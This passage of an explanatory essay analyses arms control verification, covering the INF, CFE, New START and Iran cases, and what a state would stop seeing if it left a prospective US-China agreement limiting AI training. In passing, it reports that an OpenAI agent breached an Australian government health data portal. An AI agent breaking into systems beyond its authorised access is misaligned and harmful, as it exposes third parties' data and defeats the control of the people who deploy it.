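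Talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, produced an agreement in 1972, after satellites had improved. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed permanent access to a single factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

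Soviet leaders also changed their minds and came to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them. Secrecy can therefore benefit a ministry or a general staff while harming the country as a whole.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Governments can also use spying as a respectable excuse for refusing an agreement they dislike for other reasons, which makes their stated fears hard to interpret.

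### Other explanations and later work

Some analysts put less weight on monitoring. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that rivals must be open to a deal before it is useful to discuss enforcement. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the two states want opposite things, yet they can still gain by avoiding the cost of arming. The model applies less well to a government that doesn't want to bargain at all.

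In her later work, Vaynman mostly examines when the trade-off is severe. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), she argues that a new technology helps arms control if it lets states see more from outside a rival's territory, or if the inspected state can limit what a sensor records and confirm that the limit works. A technology that improves concealment has the opposite effect, since states then need more intrusive inspections to reach the same confidence. Some of the risk is impossible to remove, because a rival can also use a list of bases open to inspection to choose targets.

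In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses and how widely each was used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors are more likely to come across unrelated secrets when a technology is more widely used.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
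| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

The pattern fits the theory, although several technologies in the last group are fairly new, so states have had less time to reach agreements about them. Vaynman and Volpe try to isolate the effect of technology and leave politics aside, but they don't claim that technology decides the outcome.

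In *Enemies in Agreement*, which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that rivals are most likely to accept intrusive monitoring when political upheaval makes them unsure of each other. In 1986 Soviet advisers were trying to work out what Reagan's political troubles meant, while American officials wondered whether Gorbachev intended to cooperate. The two governments signed the INF Treaty the following year.

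Her argument also suggests that a government gives up little by leaving an inspection treaty if it has already decided its rival will cheat, because it may ignore a reassuring report.

### A simple account of seeing and hiding

Four quantities are enough for a rough account of when lost access should deter a state from leaving:

- *S* is the value of what the state sees under the treaty.
- *r* is the chance that the other parties cut off that view after it leaves.
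- *k* is the share of the view it can replace with its own satellites, spies, allies or purchased images.
- *H* is what it gains by hiding its own forces.

The state loses more by not seeing than it gains by hiding only if *r*(1 − *k*)*S* is greater than *H*. In the table, *S* is 10 and *H* is 4.

| Chance of a cut-off (*r*) | Share replaceable (*k*) | Loss from not seeing | Gain from hiding | Larger effect |
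|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4 | Hiding |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 4 | Not seeing |
| 0 | Any | 0 | 4 | Hiding |

These numbers are also illustrative, and *S* and *H* would be very hard to measure for a real treaty. The example still shows how much the result depends on substitutes. With *r* at 0.9, the loss equals the gain when the state can replace about 56% of its view. A state that can replace 70% loses only 3 even if the others are certain to cut it off, so it still gains more by hiding than it loses.

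A cut-off can also come late. NATO kept sending Russia its CFE data for four years, so a planner looking ten years ahead would have lost at most the last six years of data, and *r* could be no higher than 0.6.

A single figure for *k* can obscure which information the state loses. Suppose that 7 of the 10 points of *S* come from counting launchers and 3 from counting warheads, and that satellites can replace 90% of the launcher points and 10% of the warhead points. After a cut-off, the state loses 0.7 points on launchers and 2.7 on warheads. Satellites replace about two-thirds of the total, but warheads account for almost four-fifths of the loss. This matters particularly for the United States, which relied on treaty access more than Russia did.

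The share of lost information a state can replace may also shrink after it leaves. CNA reports that several Russian experts suggested making the country's nuclear forces more opaque once arms control ended. While Russia was reporting where its missiles were, hiding them from satellites would have been largely pointless. CNA thought concealment might work poorly at first, then work better as American knowledge of Russian forces went out of date.

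*S* and *H* aren't independent either. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted. So part of what one state valued seeing was what the other wanted to hide. More intrusive inspections give a state more reason to stay in a treaty, but also more reason to get rid of the inspectors, so they won't necessarily keep it from leaving.

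Better satellites make it easier to agree on limits that need no inspectors, as in SALT I, but they also mean that a state loses less by leaving a treaty that provides for inspections.

The account leaves out the treaty's limits, which were often the main reason for leaving. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences, a decision that had little to do with seeing or hiding. The account also leaves out the money a state spends on replacing the monitoring it loses, the money it saves on inspections and flights, and the effect on allies. *H* should count only what rivals can't find out by other means, and it can be negative. If a rival assumes the worst about forces it can't see, hiding them may lead to an arms race or, as in Iraq, an invasion.

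### Why the states that left may be a misleading sample

States are more likely to leave a treaty when their access under it is already worth little to them. Past exits may therefore understate what access is worth to the states that stay.

Suppose a treaty has ten members. By leaving, the first would lose access worth 1 point, the second 2 points, and so on up to 10, and each would gain 4 points in other ways. The first three leave because they gain more than they lose. Someone who studied only those three would put the average loss from leaving at 2 points, although it would be 5.5 for all ten members and 7 for the seven that stay.

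In several exits, the departing state had little information to lose. The United States left the INF Treaty long after the treaty's inspections had ended, and when it left Open Skies, it had far better satellites than most of the European members that stayed.

A similar problem arises when states first negotiate a treaty. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states sign treaties that allow inspections only when they think the inspections are fairly safe. The gain from hiding should then be smaller under existing treaties than under those governments rejected, where it might easily have outweighed the loss of access. The record of past exits is therefore a poor guide to a new treaty whose inspections would reach more sensitive places.

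The expiry of START I in 2009 is less affected by this problem because the treaty ended on a fixed date, although both governments had chosen not to extend it. The fourteen months without inspections that followed suggest that even the United States, which had good reason to want access, could briefly manage without it.

A state may stay in a treaty to keep the limits on its rivals or to avoid a quarrel with its allies, even if it doesn't value the access highly. A government can also leave despite a serious loss of information if it wants something else badly enough. The states that leave may be the ones that value access least, which is a reason to distrust low estimates based on past exits, but this selection effect doesn't show how much higher the true value is.

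### When only one side is inspected

The account's prediction is clearest for one-way inspection, in which a state admits inspectors but gains no right to inspect anyone in return. For that state, *S* is zero. The state loses no information by shutting the inspectors out, so the loss of access can't deter it from doing so.

North Korea expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, in 2002, and early the next year announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It lost no information about other states by doing so, but the governments that had relied on the inspectors' reports lost that source of information about North Korea, even though they hadn't left the treaty. Only other penalties or rewards, such as sanctions or aid, could therefore have given North Korea a reason to keep the inspectors.

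Iran accepted one-way inspection too, under a 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The Iran deal came fourth with 48.8, behind START I, New START and the INF Treaty. The paper attributes the strictest rules to political symmetry, where both sides want to check on each other and can. That explanation fits Iran poorly, since Iran had no right to inspect American sites.

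Coe and Vaynman better explain what Iran was willing to show. The nuclear deal allowed extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors there might have learned more about possible weapons work, but they might also have given the United States targets.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Leaving protected no American secrets, because the deal hadn't opened any American sites to inspection. The United States didn't immediately lose all of the inspectors' information, because the IAEA reports to its member states and Iran couldn't easily cut off Washington without restricting the inspectors for everyone. At least some inspections continued for seven years. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment facility at Isfahan, which inspectors were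 due to visit the next day.

Israeli attacks prevented that visit, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran's president then put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*, a Persian-language report from November 2025. By that November, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. That September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. In November, the agency said that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to Iran's other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency was asking for inspectors to return gradually, and Libnanews found no sign of an agreed timetable.

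The International Atomic Energy Agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's measure, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The agency no longer knows how much of the material remains or where it is, and it hadn't learned the exact location of the Isfahan facility. It can't rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, though none of this shows that Iran has.

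The American withdrawal is at most an indirect cause of this loss, because Iran shut the inspectors out seven years later, after the attacks. The withdrawal may have helped bring about the attacks, since the deal had capped enrichment at 3.67% and Iran went far beyond that as the deal collapsed. Governments that had stayed in the deal in 2018 depended on the same inspectors and lost the same information as the United States did.

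## What would a state stop seeing if it left an AI agreement?

Neither the United States nor China has announced any right to inspect the other's AI data centres, count its chips or test its unreleased models. By early December 2026 the two had agreed on a series of talks and a channel for urgent messages, so a government that left would lose little information. Researchers have proposed agreements that would let states see much more, and a state that left one of those could lose a good deal of information.

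### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), largely matches the White House fact sheet described in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither report mentions inspections or data about chips. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had not specified which incidents the channel is for or what each side would tell the other.

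On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would show each government how the other tests its models, but neither would have to reveal results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has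 explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even inspectors might struggle to verify it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and an officer who approves every recommendation without thinking would still count as human involvement.

On 3 December, six American companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House did not announce any foreign access to the auditors' findings.

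The technology policy analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the United States and China would need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could tell each other about them. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

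Messages about such incidents would resemble the notifications in arms control treaties, and a state might keep receiving them after it left. The United States and Russia still send each other launch notices, because avoiding a false alarm helps the sender too. A government whose software had accidentally shut down a foreign hospital would have a similar reason to report it, but much less reason to report an accident that revealed a secret project. For that reason, Triolo thought that whether the channel survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

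### What the proposals would open

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more intrusive agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards such AI as an extinction risk.

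The proposed agreement would limit training, the process in which specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed maximum.

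To check these limits, coalition members would find existing AI chips, track new ones as factories produced them, and move both into monitored data centres. Clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be allowed only in those centres. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later replace some inspections. The agreement would also ban some research, and interviews and whistleblowers would help detect violations.

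*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides checks into those on the chip, those elsewhere in the data centre and those that rely on people. Its methods include tapping the network that links the chips, using physical sensors to estimate how much computing is done, and rerunning part of a workload. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for them. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, whom a government can send home in a day.

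Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Still, the proposals are specific enough to work out what a state would stop seeing if it joined an agreement and then left.

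### Finding the chips without a treaty

Scher and colleagues propose locating chips by combining sources including mandatory reports, challenge inspections, supply-chain records, power monitoring, public information, whistleblowers and members' own intelligence agencies. A state that left would lose the mandatory reports and the inspections but keep its spies, its satellites and access to public information.

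Satellites should be good at finding the largest data centres, which need big buildings, cooling equipment and a heavy electricity supply. They would be much worse at finding the smallest cluster that could break the proposed limit. The table gives rough figures for H100 chips, assuming that each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its peak speed in a common number format, and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The prices are scaled up from Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

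| Number of H100 chips | Price | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 22 kilowatts | 4 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 140 kilowatts | 8 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 23 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 14 megawatts | 2 days |

A thousand chips could complete a banned run in just over three weeks while drawing about as much power as a large office building, and the building housing them would not stand out in satellite images or electricity bills.

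Satellites would detect violations more easily under an agreement with a higher limit. If the limit were 10^26 operations, finishing a banned run in 90 days would take about 26,000 H100s and 36 megawatts. So the lower the limit, the more a state loses by giving up inspections. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing.

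Trade records might fill part of the gap. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a government with influence over those companies could track many sales after leaving an agreement. But U.S. sales records may now reveal less about China. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own chip industry. He thought China was many years behind, but American sales records don't cover the chips it makes itself. Washington could still track China's purchases of foreign chipmaking equipment, which would give it a rough idea of how many chips China could make, but not how many it had made.

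Even a complete list of buyers would not identify every user. Chinese organisations can rent computing power in overseas data centres, a practice the Commerce Department moved to restrict in November. The records might list a chip in a third country under a local company's name while the chip was being used to train a model for someone else.

China would probably cope better without American declarations than the United States would without Chinese ones. Large American technology companies publish their capital spending for shareholders, and local newspapers cover disputes over new data centres. Outside experts judged that public information gave Russia a similar advantage over the United States in tracking the other's nuclear forces. But total spending doesn't show what a company does with its chips, and Beijing would find it as hard as Washington would to locate a thousand of them in an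 ordinary building.

### Is a data centre like a missile with its nose cone on?

From above, a data centre training a banned model looks the same as one running a finished model to answer customers' questions, which is called inference. Counting the warheads under a missile's closed nose cone poses a similar problem. In both cases, an outside observer can at least estimate the maximum, because a known type of missile can carry only so many warheads and a building's power supply limits the number of chips it can run. An observer with no other information may assume that the missile is full or that every chip is being used for training.

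The comparison is limited because inspection findings would go out of date faster at a data centre than at a missile base. Russia would need crews, spare warheads and probably a convoy to load more warheads onto a missile. A data centre's operator could switch many of its chips from inference to training by loading different software. An inspector who found everything in order in the morning would therefore know little about what the chips were doing that evening, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want continuous access to them.

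Cheating on a small scale could also matter more with chips than with missiles. Overloading three of 300 missiles would barely affect the nuclear balance, but 1% of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 23 days. A check that reliably caught only widespread cheating would therefore be adequate for missiles but useless for this training limit.

Inspectors could check far more chips than missiles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they examine randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips, ten random checks would probably miss it, but checking 300, a tiny share of the chips in a large data centre, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

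Those odds apply only to chips at declared sites, and only if the signs of tampering remain when the inspectors arrive. Chips in an undeclared cluster would never be sampled. New START inspections had the same weakness, but a secret missile force would have needed launchers, crews and test flights, which satellites or radars might have detected.

Secrets are harder to protect when inspectors check software than when they count warheads. Russian escorts could cover the warheads so that the Americans could count them without seeing the design. With AI chips, inspectors may need to know what the software running on them does before they can tell whether it is legal. In one approach, the developer keeps records of a training run, and inspectors choose a short section to rerun on a machine they trust. If the results match the records, the developer probably described that section truthfully. But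 the rerun requires the developer's code and data, which it may want to keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a separate analysis of how to store sensitive data for such checks.

Finally, a finished model is easy to copy. Inspectors who found extra warheads could insist that Russia remove them. But if inspectors learned of a banned training run a month after it ended, the weights might already have been copied to several other places, and shutting down the original data centre wouldn't recover them. Information about a training run is therefore most useful while the run is still going on, and a state that has left the agreement is likely to find out only after it ends.

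The comparison with missiles understates what a state would lose by leaving an AI agreement. The state could still estimate a rival's capacity from outside, as the United States could count Russian launchers. But it would no longer see how the rival was using that capacity, and that use could change faster and matter more than the number of warheads on a missile.

### Models, research and people

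An agreement might also let governments see one another's test results for new models. A state that left could still test a foreign model once it went on sale, and it could study one like DeepSeek-R1 in detail because anyone can download the weights. It could not test models that a company or army kept for its own use. The state would therefore learn about commercial models later than it would have under the agreement, and it might never learn about military ones.

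Published information about AI models is already patchy. When Scher and colleagues plotted the training scale of notable models, they had confident estimates for only some because public data was lacking, even though this was peacetime and AI companies often advertise their results.

Publications would be even less help in checking a ban on research, because scientists who obeyed the ban and scientists who secretly broke it would both publish nothing on the subject. Interviews might distinguish the two groups, but a state that left would lose its right to take part in them.

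Spies and whistleblowers could tell a state more than inspectors do, since an employee may know about plans and failures that leave no trace on a chip. But leaving could make such people harder to recruit. Under an agreement, an engineer could report a violation to a recognised body. Reporting it to a foreign government that had left the agreement would look like espionage, and the engineer might go to prison. Secret sources are also hard to cite in public, as the United States found when it accused Russia over the 9M729 missile.

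### How quickly would old information lose its value?

The location of a large data centre stays useful for years because the building can't be moved, but a chip count goes out of date faster. If a rival could at most double its stock of chips each year, it could have up to 41% more than it last declared after six months, and up to four times as many after two years. By comparison, the number of warheads Russia declared rose by only 7% in the last two years for which it reported them.

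Estimates of Russian forces remained good after START I expired, but that is a poor guide to AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the parties exchanged data only every six months, as under New START, a state could lose its whole lead between two declarations. An AI agreement would therefore need much more frequent reports, and a state that left would feel their absence sooner.

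Old test results would keep some of their value. If a rival's model could find serious security flaws in software last year, the rival can presumably still do so now, since it can keep the old model. The result sets a minimum for the rival's capabilities, but newer models may be far more capable, and a state can't tell from the old result by how much.

### Would the loss deter anyone from leaving?

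A state that could no longer see a rival's AI work would struggle to get that information another way, because outsiders can see so little of how chips are used. The loss would also matter if a single training run could give the rival a large military advantage. A government that couldn't tell whether its rival was carrying out such a run might plan for the worst and speed up its own work.

A state with better algorithms could also gain a great deal by hiding them from a rival that could easily copy them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel quoted by VOA that the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. With China that close, an American company might fear Chinese inspectors far more than Russia feared American inspectors at its missile bases, because counting warheads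 doesn't help anyone build a better one. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own proposal.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes reducing this risk by inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets. That might make inspections acceptable, but inspectors who skipped small sites would miss a thousand-chip cluster, which would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit. The inspections would also be less useful to the states that carried them out, so losing them would be less of a reason to stay in the agreement.

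Most of the secrets belong to companies, but governments would get the information about foreign data centres. An AI company might therefore press its government to leave an agreement, because the company would gain privacy while others, such as an intelligence agency, would lose information. A government can also keep its domestic reporting rules after it leaves, so it would lose information only about foreign companies.

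A lead in AI doesn't always make a government secretive. Chan thought Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead made it easier for him to approve the AI talks with China. But so far those talks concern testing methods and emergency messages, which expose far less than inspecting chips in person would. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Losing access would probably matter most to a state that was unsure what its rival was doing and had no urgent project to hide. It would matter least to a state that left to build a banned model, which is also the state an AI agreement would most need to keep. That state would value secrecy highly and might care little about proof that its rivals were obeying a limit it had already decided to break.

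Scher and colleagues mention other penalties for countries that hold out, such as sanctions and visa bans, and they would disrupt dangerous AI development if necessary. A state that expected attacks on its data centres would be unlikely to base its decision on the loss of inspection reports.

### An automatic cut-off

Treaty terms can still put more of the loss on the state that leaves. The simplest term would require members to stop sending that state data as soon as it stopped sending its own. NATO took four years to stop sending Russia data under the CFE Treaty, and an automatic rule would have removed that delay. A similar delay under an AI agreement would benefit the departing state more, because a year of fresh data could cover several generations of models.

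The disadvantage of a cut-off is that the remaining members can lose information too. Suppose a government expels inspectors but continues to report its chips. If the other members must then withhold everything, the government has no reason to keep reporting, and they lose their last official information about it. They could avoid this by withholding only the kind of access the government has refused, much as the United States matched Russia's steps one by one after Russia suspended New START.

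An automatic rule could also turn a mistake into a crisis. If a monitoring device failed or a company sent its report late, the gap would count as a refusal. Members could allow a short period to correct such errors, though a state planning to leave could use that time to collect more data. The incident channel should probably stay open in any case, since both sides are most likely to need it when they have stopped trusting each other.

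### Inspections during the notice period

The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and an AI agreement could keep inspectors in place for a similar period. In six months, a thousand H100s could complete almost eight consecutive training runs at the proposed limit. With inspectors present, the other members would have a good chance of seeing any runs in declared data centres. They could also demand a full count of chips at the start and forbid the departing state to move any out of monitored sites until the notice period ended. New START's inspectors relied on a similar freeze, although it covered a single base and lasted about a day.

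But a state that is preparing to compete would also keep its own inspectors in other countries. It could use its last six months in the agreement to learn as much as it could about its rivals' methods, and those rivals would want to remove its inspectors as early as possible. The remaining members might protect their secrets by restricting visits to checks that reveal little about software, such as counting chips and reading meters, but the departing state would then have less to lose by leaving.

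A promise to keep admitting inspectors is also easiest to break when inspections matter most, because a government in a hurry to train a banned model could skip the notice period by declaring a suspension, as Russia did with New START. The rule would work better if the departing state's own inspectors lost their access on the day it turned other states' inspectors away.

### Pooling the data among those who stay

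Members of an AI agreement could pool declarations and inspection reports, as Open Skies members pooled pictures from their flights. A state that left would then seem to lose far more information than any single member that stayed.

This would be less one-sided than it sounds for the countries that matter most. Suppose an agreement has ten members, and the United States has 50% of the chips, China has 30% and the other eight have 2.5% each. Suppose also that seeing a member's data is worth exactly its share of the chips. These shares are invented, but a world with two leading AI powers would produce a similar pattern.

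| State that leaves | Share of chips it stops seeing | Share each remaining member stops seeing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 50% |
| China | 70% | 30% |
| One of the eight smaller members | 97.5% | 2.5% |

Pooling would give a small country a strong reason to stay. If the United States left, however, every other member would lose sight of as many chips as the United States did. This would be almost like New START, where one party's exit ended monitoring under the treaty for both. Scher and colleagues call the participation of the United States and China the key to any agreement, yet pooling would put the least pressure to stay on the United States.

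Pooling data also creates more places for secrets to leak. Ten governments would hold data that only two might otherwise have seen, and any of them could pass it to the state that had left, as Belarus could have done for Russia under the CFE Treaty. A copied file would be even harder to trace than a list of tanks.

An international agency could reduce the danger by collecting the detailed data itself and telling members only whether each site had complied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests such an agency as an eventual goal, with powers to set standards, monitor and inspect. Companies might accept this more readily than visits by a rival government's officers. But a member that had received only a yes or no for each site would lose little more than those answers by leaving.
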